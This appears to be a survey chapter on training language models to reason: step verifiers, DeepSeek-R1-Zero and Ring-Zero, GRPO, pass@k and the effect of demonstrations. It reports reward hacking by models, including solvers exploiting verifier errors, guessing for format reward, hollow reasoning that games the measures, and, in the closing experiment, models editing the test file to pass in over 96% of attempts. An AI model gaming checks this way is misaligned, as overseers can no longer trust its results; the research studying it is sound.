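A checker's score on the test, called F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the exact first mistake and the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker that passes everything therefore scores zero. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on each of three kinds of label and compared the results. The last column gives the average best-of-8 accuracy on seven other tests.

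| Source of the step labels | Training examples | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 65.9% |
| A judge (Qwen2.5-72B) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 64.9% |

Estimated labels did best on the easiest problems, but their scores fell sharply on the hard ones. Human labels did much better there, with less than a third of the data and only MATH problems in training. They also worked on solutions from other models, since GPT-4 wrote the solutions in PRM800K but none of those in the test. This counts against Wang and colleagues' explanation. The best-of-8 column reverses the order, although the differences there are small and a majority vote, at 66.2%, beat all three. The earlier result seems to have depended partly on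 the measure.

Zhang and colleagues found out why best-of-N can make a weak checker look better than it is. Several open process reward models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions, which suggests that they were mainly scoring the answer. On 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions with right answers, a verifier trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the mistake in 1.2%, and one trained on PRM800K in 28.2%.

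To fix this, they kept a training solution only when the continuations and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was, which left about 40% of the data. Their best verifier, with 72 billion parameters, located 64.5% of those mistakes and averaged 78.3 over the whole test. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model given only a prompt, averaged 87.9, and its score dropped less on the hardest problems.

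Trained step checkers have improved slowly since then. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, from September 2026, reports a method that does better on MATH, but the 2025 verifiers from Zhang and colleagues still have the strongest overall result in its comparison. The paper attributes their lead to their large set of step annotations. A verifier trained on automatically guessed labels did very badly. *LeanPRM*, published a month later, gets its ground truth from Lean instead. It uses Lean's step labels to train a verifier that reads only prose, so the formal check is needed only during training.

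These scores describe verifiers that only read solutions. When a verifier also supplies the reward in training, the solver can learn to exploit its mistakes. *VeriGate* (2026) traces this risk to the imperfect labels used to train the verifier. Liu and colleagues conclude that step verifiers are often better than verifiers trained on final answers for choosing among solutions, but that their advantage in reinforcement learning is much less clear. DeepSeek avoided learned rewards for reasoning when it trained R1-Zero, though it later trained a verifier for whole proofs.

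### What theory guarantees

A solver that adapts to its verifier keeps producing reasoning that the verifier hasn't seen. In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2026) prove what a step checker can learn under these conditions. Their checker receives one solution at a time and must either identify the first faulty step or accept the whole solution. An expert then reveals the correct verdict, and the checker updates. The theorems hold for solutions in any order and from any source, even a solver that reacts to the checker's verdicts, so new solutions don't have to resemble earlier ones.

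They do require that an expert can judge each step from the problem and the steps before it, and that the checker starts with a known class of candidate rules, one of which always agrees with the expert. The total number of mistakes then has an exact minimum, which depends on the class and on how many false acceptances one allows. Balcan and colleagues prove that this minimum is given by a quantity they define, the soundness-completeness Littlestone dimension.

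Allowing a checker one false acceptance can prevent many false rejections. Suppose exactly one of 100 rules of inference is invalid, and the checker has to learn which one from an expert's corrections. If it must never accept a false step, it has to reject each rule the first time it sees it, and it may reject 99 valid rules before it identifies the invalid one. If it is allowed one false acceptance, it can accept every rule until the expert corrects it, and so make only one mistake in total.

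A checker like this can also improve a weak solver. A solver that gets each step right 10% of the time has a one in ten billion chance of writing ten correct steps in a row. If a perfect checker lets it try each step up to 50 times, the chance rises to about 95%. The theorem also covers imperfect checkers and groups of solvers, provided that at least one solver always has some small chance of producing a correct next step. An imperfect checker's false acceptances determine how often the system outputs wrong reasoning, while its false rejections mostly make the system give up. Without further assumptions, though, the checker could approve a long series of correct but useless steps that never reach a solution.

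Balcan and colleagues also study whether a checker can learn from expert examples alone. A checker trained on records of a solver working with an expert checker may, once deployed, wrongly reject a step that the expert would have accepted. The solver then tries something else and may make a kind of mistake that almost never occurs in the records, so the checker accepts it. The researchers construct a case in which this makes false acceptances far more frequent than if the expert had corrected the checker's own verdicts, and the gap grows with the complexity of the class of rules. However, they prove that if each problem has only a few correct solutions and an expert has written out all of them, those solutions can replace the expert during training. A multi-step calculation might meet that condition, but most proofs can be written in too many ways.

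None of this guarantees that a finished verifier, such as the one trained on PRM800K, will judge unfamiliar reasoning correctly. The theorems limit how many mistakes a checker makes while an expert keeps correcting it, and they assume that the right rule was among its candidates from the start. Nobody knows whether this assumption holds for a language model that judges prose.

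## DeepSeek-R1-Zero and Ring-Zero: training without demonstrations

A checker can improve a weak solver as long as the solver sometimes succeeds. A model might therefore learn to reason from its own successful attempts, without copying an expert's solutions. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022) came close to this with GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. The researchers used 9,741 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, such as where you put your grapes just before checking out, with right answers but no reasoning. The only demonstrations were ten worked examples in the prompt. GPT-J wrote reasoning and an answer for every question, and the researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-J on the attempts with right answers. They then had the new model attempt the questions again, and repeated the cycle until accuracy stopped rising.

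A model trained this way learns nothing from the questions it gets wrong. For those questions, the researchers gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and trained it on the reasoning as if there had been no hint. The model, GPT-J, reached 72.5% accuracy on held-out questions, compared with 36.6% when it had only the ten examples and 60.0% when it trained on answers without reasoning. GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0% after training on the answers alone.

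The method needs a model that already does better than chance. It failed with GPT-2, an older and smaller model, even on addition. The method also keeps any reasoning that ends in the right answer, and a blind guess on a five-option question is right 20% of the time. Some of the solutions it kept said only that the answer must have a certain property and that one option has it, so that option is correct. Zelikman and colleagues sampled more varied solutions to find more right answers, but many of the extra right answers came from wrong reasoning. On addition problems, the written working eventually became meaningless.

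### How R1-Zero learned

In *DeepSeek-R1*, the Chinese company DeepSeek (2025) trained a model without the ten examples. It applied reinforcement learning directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a base model with 671 billion parameters. The prompt described a conversation in which an assistant thinks about a question and then answers it, and specified separate pairs of tags for the reasoning and the answer. It included no worked examples or advice on how to reason.

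At each training step, the model wrote 16 solutions to each of 32 questions. A program then gave every solution two rewards of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for using the tags. For programming questions, it ran the code on test cases instead of comparing answers.

The training algorithm, group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each solution with the others for the same question. A solution's "advantage" is

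A = (its reward − the group's mean reward) / the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model writes four solutions to the pen problem and only one reaches 30. The rewards for correctness are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. The solution that reached 30 has an advantage of 0.75/0.433, or 1.73, and the others have −0.58 each. If all four use the tags properly, the format reward raises every score equally and leaves the advantages unchanged.

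Training then makes solutions with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. Write ρ for the probability of a solution under the updated model divided by its probability under the old one. GRPO maximises the group's average of

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) − βD.

The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so making a good solution much more likely in a single update brings no extra benefit. D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy of itself, and the constant β sets the penalty for drifting. An older algorithm, PPO, usually needs a second model of similar size to predict the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward instead, which saves a lot of memory and computation.

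The advantage applies to the whole text of a solution, including any false steps. Correct solutions have more influence when they are rare. One correct solution among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, but when 15 are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.26.

If all the solutions to a problem get the same reward, there is no difference between them for the model to learn from. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has only a 15% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. So R1-Zero, like GPT-J, could learn only from problems it could already solve occasionally.

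### Results, and what R1 added

R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American competition for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. Taking a majority vote among several solutions raised it to 86.7%. Both figures are above the average for human competitors. DeepSeek removed test questions from its training text by searching for matching strings of words, but acknowledges that this can't catch paraphrases. R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese national olympiad (CNMO), which is a better test of unfamiliar problems because it took place after the cutoff date for the base model's training text.

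The solutions also grew much longer, often to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. In one solution the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back over its algebra. DeepSeek takes this as a sign that the model had taught itself to reflect. But length and accuracy both jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length, and "wait" became common at about the same time, so the higher limit may explain part of the change.

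R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese, the main languages of its training text. For the public model, R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and first fine-tuned it on thousands of worked examples, called "cold-start" data. To make them, DeepSeek kept R1-Zero's correct and readable solutions, had people rewrite some in a conversational style, gave those to a language model as examples for rewriting more, and had people check the results. DeepSeek describes the motive as mainly "product-driven" and says that the vivid style of R1's reasoning reflects DeepSeek's own engineering. People therefore contributed mostly the style of these worked examples.

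R1 then went through reinforcement learning, a second round of fine-tuning, and more reinforcement learning. That fine-tuning used about 800,000 examples, most of them solutions by an earlier version of R1. The table gives the scores at each stage. GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, and IF-Eval tests whether a model follows instructions about format.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | CNMO 2024 | GPQA Diamond | IF-Eval |
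|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% | 88.1% | 75.8% | 46.6% |
| Base model after cold start | 59.0% | 58.0% | 66.1% | 71.7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 73.9% | 70.7% | 72.0% |
| After second fine-tuning | 78.1% | 77.3% | 71.2% | 78.1% |
| R1 | 79.8% | 78.8% | 71.5% | 83.3% |

The finished R1 followed instructions far better than R1-Zero, but it scored nine points lower on the olympiad and four points lower on the science questions. The lower scores are consistent with DeepSeek's view that human-style demonstrations can limit a model. However, the models also differed in their data, rewards and probably length of training, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the demonstrations. R1 was also rewarded for keeping to a single language, and in a separate test on a smaller model, that reward slightly lowered coding scores.

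### Ring-Zero: a trillion parameters

In July 2026, Tang, Cao and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Ring-Zero* with a larger base model, Ling-2.5-1T, which has a trillion parameters, 63 billion of them active at a time. They also trained a 104-billion-parameter model for comparison.

The first stage resembled R1-Zero's training, with 16 solutions per question, rewards for correctness and format, and a length limit that rose from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The solutions became long and repetitive, so the researchers collected the trained model's shortest correct solutions, had the model cut out redundant parts, and fine-tuned the original base model on the result. This is similar to what Zelikman and colleagues did, because the model produced the demonstrations itself. A second stage of reinforcement learning used a formula that no longer favoured long solutions. In a third stage, the model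 learned to work within a small, medium or large length limit, with some loss of accuracy.

| Model | AIME 2026 | HMMT February 2026 | IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 104B, first stage | 65.3% | 50.3% | – |
| 1T, first stage | 84.2% | 66.2% | 59.3% |
| 1T, after fine-tuning on its own solutions | 88.1% | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| 1T, second stage | 92.5% | 78.1% | 72.7% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 98.3% | 96.7% | 91.4% |

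HMMT is a competition run by students at Harvard and MIT, and IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad problems with short answers. Tang and colleagues call these results competitive with leading models. That is fair for AIME, but GPT-5.5 was almost 19 points ahead on the two harder tests.

The larger model learned faster and scored higher, reaching 89.1% on AIME 2024 after 3,600 steps, while the smaller one reached 71.7% after 5,200. The smaller model also needed an extra, hand-designed reward to organise its work and check its answers, which the larger one did without it. Since larger models start with more knowledge from their training text, this is further evidence that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model has already learned.

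The experiment also gives reason to doubt that longer solutions reflect better thinking. During the first stage, solutions kept growing even for easy questions that the model got right at the first attempt. When the researchers doubled the length limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens for the smaller model, solutions became nearly twice as long but the reward hardly rose. They attribute the growth to the training formula, which gave longer solutions more weight.

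The model learned to guess when it was running out of space. A guess in the right format earns at least the format reward, which is more than the zero reward for an unfinished solution. When asked how many triangles there are in a 10-by-10 grid with one diagonal drawn in, the model wrote that it would "make an educated guess" and answered 20, which is the number of the smallest triangles only; the full number is 110.

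Tang and colleagues wanted the reasoning to be readable as well as correct. They had a judge compare Ring-Zero's solutions to 90 AIME problems with those of four other models, and it usually found Ring-Zero's easier to follow. On problems that all five models solved, Ring-Zero's solutions averaged 6,368 tokens, less than half the length of the others. But the researchers report no test with human readers, and they told the judge to disregard whether the final answer was correct.

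A readable solution can also contain a bad step. The paper showcases Ring-Zero's solution to an HMMT problem that reduces to choosing the best order for filling eight blocks with the integers from 1 to 250. The solution gives the rule that blocks belonging to more sets should be filled first, then uses an order that breaks this rule. Its answer, 499, is correct, but following the rule would have given 518.

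### What still came from people

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning needed no human-written reasoning, and DeepSeek presents the model as proof that reinforcement learning removes the need for it. But people still supplied much of what the model learned from.

Most of the questions and reference answers came from people. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The mathematics problems came from exams and competitions, up to international olympiad level. Some of the logic puzzles were machine-made. DeepSeek left out mathematical proofs because it could not check them reliably, so the training covered only problems with short answers or runnable tests. All the science questions were multiple-choice, with four to eight options, so a random guess was rewarded as correct between an eighth and a quarter of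 the time.

*Absolute Zero* (2025), by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, also removes the human-written problems. One model invents short programming tasks and solves them. A task may be to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a certain output, or write a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter supplies the correct results in place of a human-written answer key, and the model gets a higher reward for inventing tasks that it can solve only some of the time. The method still starts from a pretrained model and is limited to tasks that a program can check.

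The base model's training text is harder to do without. In its supplement, DeepSeek writes that this text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and that it didn't deliberately add machine-written data. But some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. The text also included a lot of mathematics and code, and so a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". DeepSeek says this material enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Nobody has measured how much of R1-Zero's ability came from human reasoning and how much from other models' answers.

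Ring-Zero's solutions show traces of its training text. The model writes that it "might have a brain fart here", decides to "wing it", and jokes. No reward encouraged this language, and Tang and colleagues think it came from internet forums. The model also divided its work into numbered steps without being told to. Tang and colleagues treat this as a strategy it discovered, but it could equally have come from the training text, which may have contained many numbered solutions by people and chatbots. They concede that if a mathematical idea is missing from the training text, reinforcement learning "cannot magically invent" it.

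### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

If the base model could already produce plausible solutions, reinforcement learning may only make the good ones more likely. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. With a large k, pass@k estimates the share of problems the model can solve at all.

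To reduce chance variation, the researchers draw n solutions to each problem, where n is at least k, and count the correct ones, c. The estimate for the problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With one correct solution out of four, for example, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or 50%.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. Its average pass@1 is 16%, but its pass@100 is 93%, because it will probably solve the harder problem at least once in 100 attempts. If training raises the first success rate to 90% and reduces the second to zero, pass@1 rises to 45% and pass@100 falls to 50%.

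Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with a few attempts, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, as it trains with GRPO on olympiad-level problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
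|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the improvement on new problems came in the first 150 steps. After that, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but only 3 on the new ones, so the later training mostly helped with problems the model had already practised. Pass@256 fell slowly, and some of the other algorithms tested left it about level with the base model's.

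They also found that on AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once and its trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had not, but failed to solve four that the starting model had.

Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues drew 1,024 solutions per problem. That many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. So they removed problems that the base model could sometimes guess without working, then read the solutions to the hardest of those left. The base model had answered seven of these correctly. It had written at least one sound solution for five of the seven and none for another, and the last was unclear. This is a very small sample, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where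 a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests.

Their other evidence is that the trained model's solutions have low perplexity under the base model, which means that the base model gives their tokens a high probability on average. This evidence is weaker because it comes from two problems and because an average can hide a few unlikely but important choices. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model would give three of them a probability of one in a thousand. Those three raise the perplexity by only about 2%, but they make the whole solution about a billion times less likely. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) attributes the benefit of training to a few decisions of this kind, which the base model would not make.

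The same paper cites work that supports Yue and colleagues. Karan and Du (2025) did not train the base model further. They changed only how they sampled from it, raising the probability of each solution to a power. With a power of 2, for instance, a solution four times as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. Their results on a standard set of competition problems were close to those of GRPO. In November 2026, *What Broke & Why* (2026) reported another case of the original pattern. Training a 14-billion-parameter model raised its pass@1 by 2.1 points but lowered its pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%.

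Tang and colleagues got a different result at a larger scale. Their pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. They conclude that during reinforcement learning a model first discovers new ways to reason and then learns to use them more reliably. The early rise is evidence against the claim that training only narrows what a model can do. But their base model rarely wrote out its steps before training, so some of the rise may come from learning to do that. They also describe the discovered abilities as dormant in the base model, which is close to Yue and colleagues' position.

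The limit may also come from how current methods explore. Yue and colleagues suggest that better exploration could help a model find reasoning that its base model would not produce, and Tang and colleagues think that the problems should get harder as the model improves. Zelikman and colleagues' addition experiment is an older example of step-by-step progress. GPT-J started with less than 1% accuracy on two-digit sums and almost zero on longer ones. Without hints, it usually mastered each length only after the previous one, because success on shorter sums helped it solve longer ones often enough to learn from them. After further training with hints on longer sums, it solved many that were longer than any it had practised. Adding longer numbers repeats a known procedure, though, so this is little evidence of whether a model can find a new idea in mathematics.

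The dispute matters less to someone who needs one reliable answer. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which assumes a perfect checker that can pick out the right one. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier did worse when it had too many solutions to choose from, and an open research problem has no answer key. Without a perfect checker, a model that is right 28% of the time is more useful than one that is right 10% of the time, even if it can no longer solve a few problems that it used to solve once in 256 attempts.

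Yue and colleagues found that demonstrations worked better than reinforcement learning for reaching problems that the base model can't solve. A 7-billion-parameter model that learned from R1's written solutions had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k they tested. Tang and colleagues saw a similar advantage in accuracy. Their 104-billion-parameter model scored 65.3% on AIME 2026 after its own reinforcement learning, and 78.0% after fine-tuning on solutions from a model already trained with reinforcement learning.

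## What demonstrations add: controlled experiments

Comparing R1 with R1-Zero can't isolate the effect of demonstrations. In smaller experiments, researchers can change one thing at a time and examine the reasoning as well as the accuracy. Since an outcome reward depends only on the final answer, demonstrations might improve the reasoning even where they don't improve the answers.

In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether small models use the reasoning they write and whether an outsider could check it. Either can be true without the other, since a model may write out a clear solution when its answer was already settled, or depend on notes too vague for anyone else to follow.

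### Two measures of written reasoning

Their measure of use, causal importance, tests whether cutting the reasoning short changes the answer. Suppose the reasoning has T tokens and the model then gives the answer y. Write pₖ for the probability of y if the model has to answer after only the first k tokens. Then

causal importance = the average of JS(pₖ, p_T) over k = 1, …, T.

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probabilities are. It is

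JS(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − (H(p) + H(q))/2,

where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the uncertainty of an event with probability p. The divergence is 0 when p and q are equal, and 1 when one is 0 and the other is 1.

Suppose the reasoning in the pen problem is cut at four points, and the probability of answering 30 is 10% after a quarter of the reasoning and after half of it, and 95% after three quarters and at the end. The divergence between 10% and the final 95% is 0.62 at each of the first two cuts and 0 at the last two, so the average is 0.31. If the probability is 95% at all four points, the score is 0, and most of the reasoning made no difference.

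The other measure, sufficiency, tests whether a second model can recover the answer from the reasoning alone. The researchers delete the answer from the reasoning and ask GPT-4o-mini to follow what is left, once with the question and once without it. Write q for the question, t′ for the remaining text and ŷ for GPT-4o-mini's answer. Then

sufficiency = 1 if ŷ(q, t′) = ŷ(t′), and 0 otherwise.

The text "Three boxes of 12 make 36 pens, and 36 less 6 is" leads a reader to 30 with or without the question, so it scores 1. "Multiply the boxes by the pens in each, then subtract the pens given away" scores 0 because a reader needs the question to get to 30.

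Yu and colleagues call sufficiency a permissive measure, because reasoning can score 1 with necessary steps missing. Sufficiency also doesn't test whether the steps are true. A reader who follows "Three boxes of 12 make 34 pens, and 34 less 6 is" will get 28 with or without the question, so reasoning with this false step can still score 1. A low score is more informative, because it means the text gives a reader very little to check.

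### What outcome rewards did on 40 tasks

The main experiment used Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could already follow instructions but had not been trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning. The 40 tasks came from Reasoning Gym, a collection of exercises that a program can score, such as rotating a matrix, solving a small sudoku or decoding a cipher. For each task, the model was trained on 20,000 examples with GRPO and an outcome reward.

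Causal importance fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and sufficiency on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points, and tasks that started with low scores rarely recovered. On the sudoku task, the trained model restated the rules and wrote that it would deduce the missing numbers, but its reasoning ended there. On a geometry task, however, it worked out slopes and equations and found where the lines met.

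This is probably because many of these tasks don't need written reasoning. The researchers trained the model again on the same tasks but made it answer without writing out reasoning first. On tasks where both measures ended below 0.15, the models that wrote out reasoning were on average about 5 points less accurate than those that answered directly. On tasks where at least one measure ended high, they were 18 points more accurate. So where the reasoning didn't contribute to the reward, training put no pressure on it to stay informative.

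This may be less of a problem with harder questions or larger models. With a 7-billion-parameter model, sufficiency generally rose, though causal importance stayed near zero on some tasks. On the hardest problems in MATH, training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42.

But better scores on both measures don't guarantee correct reasoning. The paper prints one of the longer, more detailed solutions from the MATH experiment. The problem asks for the area of the region where y is at least |x| and at most 3 − |x|. The region is a square with corners at (0, 0), (1.5, 1.5), (0, 3) and (−1.5, 1.5), and an area of 4.5. The model instead described a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5). The triangle's area is also 4.5, so the solution earned the full reward.

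### Two remedies

Yu and colleagues then tried adding demonstrations for eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero. They had o3-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, write out solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B on the reasoning but not on the final answers, and then ran the same reinforcement learning as before. The table gives approximate averages at the end of training.

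| Demonstrations | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without demonstrations to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Such a large improvement from a few dozen examples suggests that the model could carry out these procedures but rarely tried them without examples. The sufficiency scores are a little less impressive than they look, because o3-mini was prompted to make sure that a verifier could follow the reasoning to the same answer, which is almost the definition of sufficiency.

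The other remedy needs no demonstrations. The researchers added one of the two measures to the reward, so that an attempt earned

reward = outcome reward + sufficiency, or
reward = outcome reward + causal importance.

Rewarding one measure usually improved the other as well, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. The obvious way to inflate the sufficiency score is to copy the question into the reasoning, so the researchers rescored it with any paraphrase of the question removed. Most of the evidence still pointed to an improvement.

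Some of the printed examples are less reassuring. One task asks for the smallest number of swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. After training with the sufficiency reward, the model considered a string of five ones and six zeros, calculated that each of two patterns needed ten swaps, and answered −1 "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps", although three swaps are enough. After training with the causal importance reward, it wrote two long lists of unexplained numbers and then the answer 557. Such text can score well because the measure leaves the stated answer in the reasoning. If a model makes up a number in the last line of its reasoning and then repeats it as its answer, the answer depends on the text.

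On this evidence, the extra rewards make the reasoning more explicit, while demonstrations can also teach the model a method. Yu and colleagues found that the extra rewards did not reliably help on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero.

### Learning from few or unreliable answers

All of these experiments had thousands of problems with correct reference answers. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead gave models only eight training problems, replaced many of the reference answers with wrong ones, or removed the answers altogether. In the last case, the reward came from the model's confidence or from agreement with its own most common answer.

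Qwen models coped best with few problems or wrong answers, in both mathematics and science. When trained on eight mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B kept improving on them for about 300 steps and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems that weren't in the training. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came close to its highest training reward after only 55 steps and gained 10.8 points. The Qwen models also kept their gains when 70% of the reference answers were wrong, whereas Llama got worse once half were wrong. In mathematics, Llama's training reward was nearly the same however many answers were wrong, which suggests it was memorising the answers.

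Training without any reference answers mostly failed. The confidence reward eventually made every model worse, and the agreement reward worked only for Qwen2.5-Math. Qwen2.5-3B, for example, earned the full agreement reward for a wrong answer to a science question about preparing a sucrose solution. It correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams, but its final answer no longer depended on the calculation. It answered 0 in that attempt and in all the others, so the attempts agreed.

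Rahman and colleagues suspected that Llama failed because its reasoning didn't support its answers. They had OpenAI's o3 judge the reasoning, and in mathematics, far fewer of Llama's correct answers than of Qwen's had reasoning that justified them. Llama's solutions were more varied than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not the cause. The judgments covered only eight problems at a time, with 16 attempts at each, but other judges largely agreed with o3 on a small sample.

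To test whether demonstrations help, researchers fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning. One set of demonstrations contained the long, exploratory reasoning that came before each solution, and the other contained only the tidy solution. In some runs, they first trained the model on another 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

Only the long reasoning let the model learn much from eight problems or from agreement with its own answers. Rahman and colleagues plot the gains without giving figures and call them modest for the ordinary base model. After the extra mathematical text, the gains were much larger and also appeared when 70% of the reference answers were wrong. The same extra text followed by tidy solutions helped only a little, and only in the runs with wrong answers. The tidy solutions also included numbered steps,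 so the benefit of the long reasoning seems to come from seeing how someone works towards a solution.

The paper concludes that this kind of fine-tuning is necessary when supervision is weak. The direct evidence comes from one 3-billion-parameter model in one subject, and the Qwen models learned without this fine-tuning from eight problems or from mostly wrong answers. Qwen2.5-Math had already been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, which probably contained many worked solutions. A model that has seen enough reasoning in its training text may not need separate demonstrations.

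### Unreachable formats and poor examples

Demonstrations matter most when a model can't earn any reward without them. In *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models*, Noonan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models to turn documents into a database of simple facts and then answer questions by looking up those facts. For example, to say where the co-writer of the song "In My Blood" was born, the model looks up the co-writer, Jessica Origliasso, and then her birthplace, Albany Creek in Queensland. Each lookup has to follow an exact format with special markers.

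Reinforcement learning straight from the base model collapsed, even with a tailored prompt and extra rewards for the format. The model rarely produced a valid lookup and answered from memory instead. Fine-tuning it first on examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash solved this. A little fine-tuning was enough, since models that started reinforcement learning from an early fine-tuning checkpoint ended up about as accurate as those that started from the final one. For the 4-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning then raised average accuracy from 36.8% to 46.6%. Once the demonstrations had enabled the model to succeed on some attempts, most of the later improvement came from the reward.

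But poor demonstrations can do lasting harm. In *VideoAuto-R1*, Liu, Zhuge and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL, a model that answers questions about videos. They tried fine-tuning it first on an existing set of written reasoning about videos.

| Training | VideoMME | MVBench | VideoMMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% | 67.1% | 54.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 60.1% | 64.0% | 53.8% |
| Reinforcement learning | 66.1% | 71.2% | 56.4% |
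| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 61.7% | 64.3% | 53.5% |

Fine-tuning lowered all three scores, and reinforcement learning afterwards did not make up the loss. The researchers blame the low quality of the reasoning in the examples, but they didn't repeat the test with better ones, and the subject may also have contributed. Three existing video models did slightly better on VideoMME when they answered at once than when they reasoned first, because most of its questions depend on seeing what happens. VideoMMMU, which includes science lectures with equations, was the only benchmark where written reasoning helped all three. A detailed prompt was enough to teach the model the response format, so it didn't need demonstrations for that.

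### Using demonstrations as part of the reward

So far the demonstrations have come before reinforcement learning. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, use them during it. A second model, the discriminator, learns to tell demonstrations from the solver's outputs, while the solver learns from the reward

R = C × D.

C is 1 if the output passes an automatic check and 0 otherwise, and D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the output is a demonstration. A correct output therefore gets a higher reward if it looks like a person wrote it.

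Demonstrations help with qualities that the automatic check ignores. In one experiment, a model had to repair faulty Python programs, with 22,000 repairs by human programmers as demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning with tests taught it to rewrite whole programs, although the prompt told it not to. The combined reward raised accuracy from 50% to 65%, about as much as ordinary reinforcement learning did, and kept the changes about as small as a person's. Using the discriminator's score alone also kept the changes small but did not improve accuracy.

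The method also discourages a model from repeating whatever earns a reward. When a model wrote stories to please a judge, ordinary reinforcement learning made more than half of them ominous, compared with about 10% of the human stories. If the discriminator relied on tone alone and saw equal numbers of human and model stories, the chance that an ominous story came from a person would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5), or 17%, so the solver would earn little for writing another one. With the combined reward, the model's stories beat human ones 22% of the time, up from 2%, and were more varied than those from ordinary reinforcement learning.

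In a third experiment, the model had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but it could also pass by editing the file that tested its answer. Ordinary reinforcement learning led to cheating in more than 96% of attempts, even when the model had first been fine-tuned on demonstrations. The combined reward reduced this to 1% and raised true accuracy from 20% to 60%, even though a tenth of the demonstrations, which came from OpenAI's o4-mini, also cheated.

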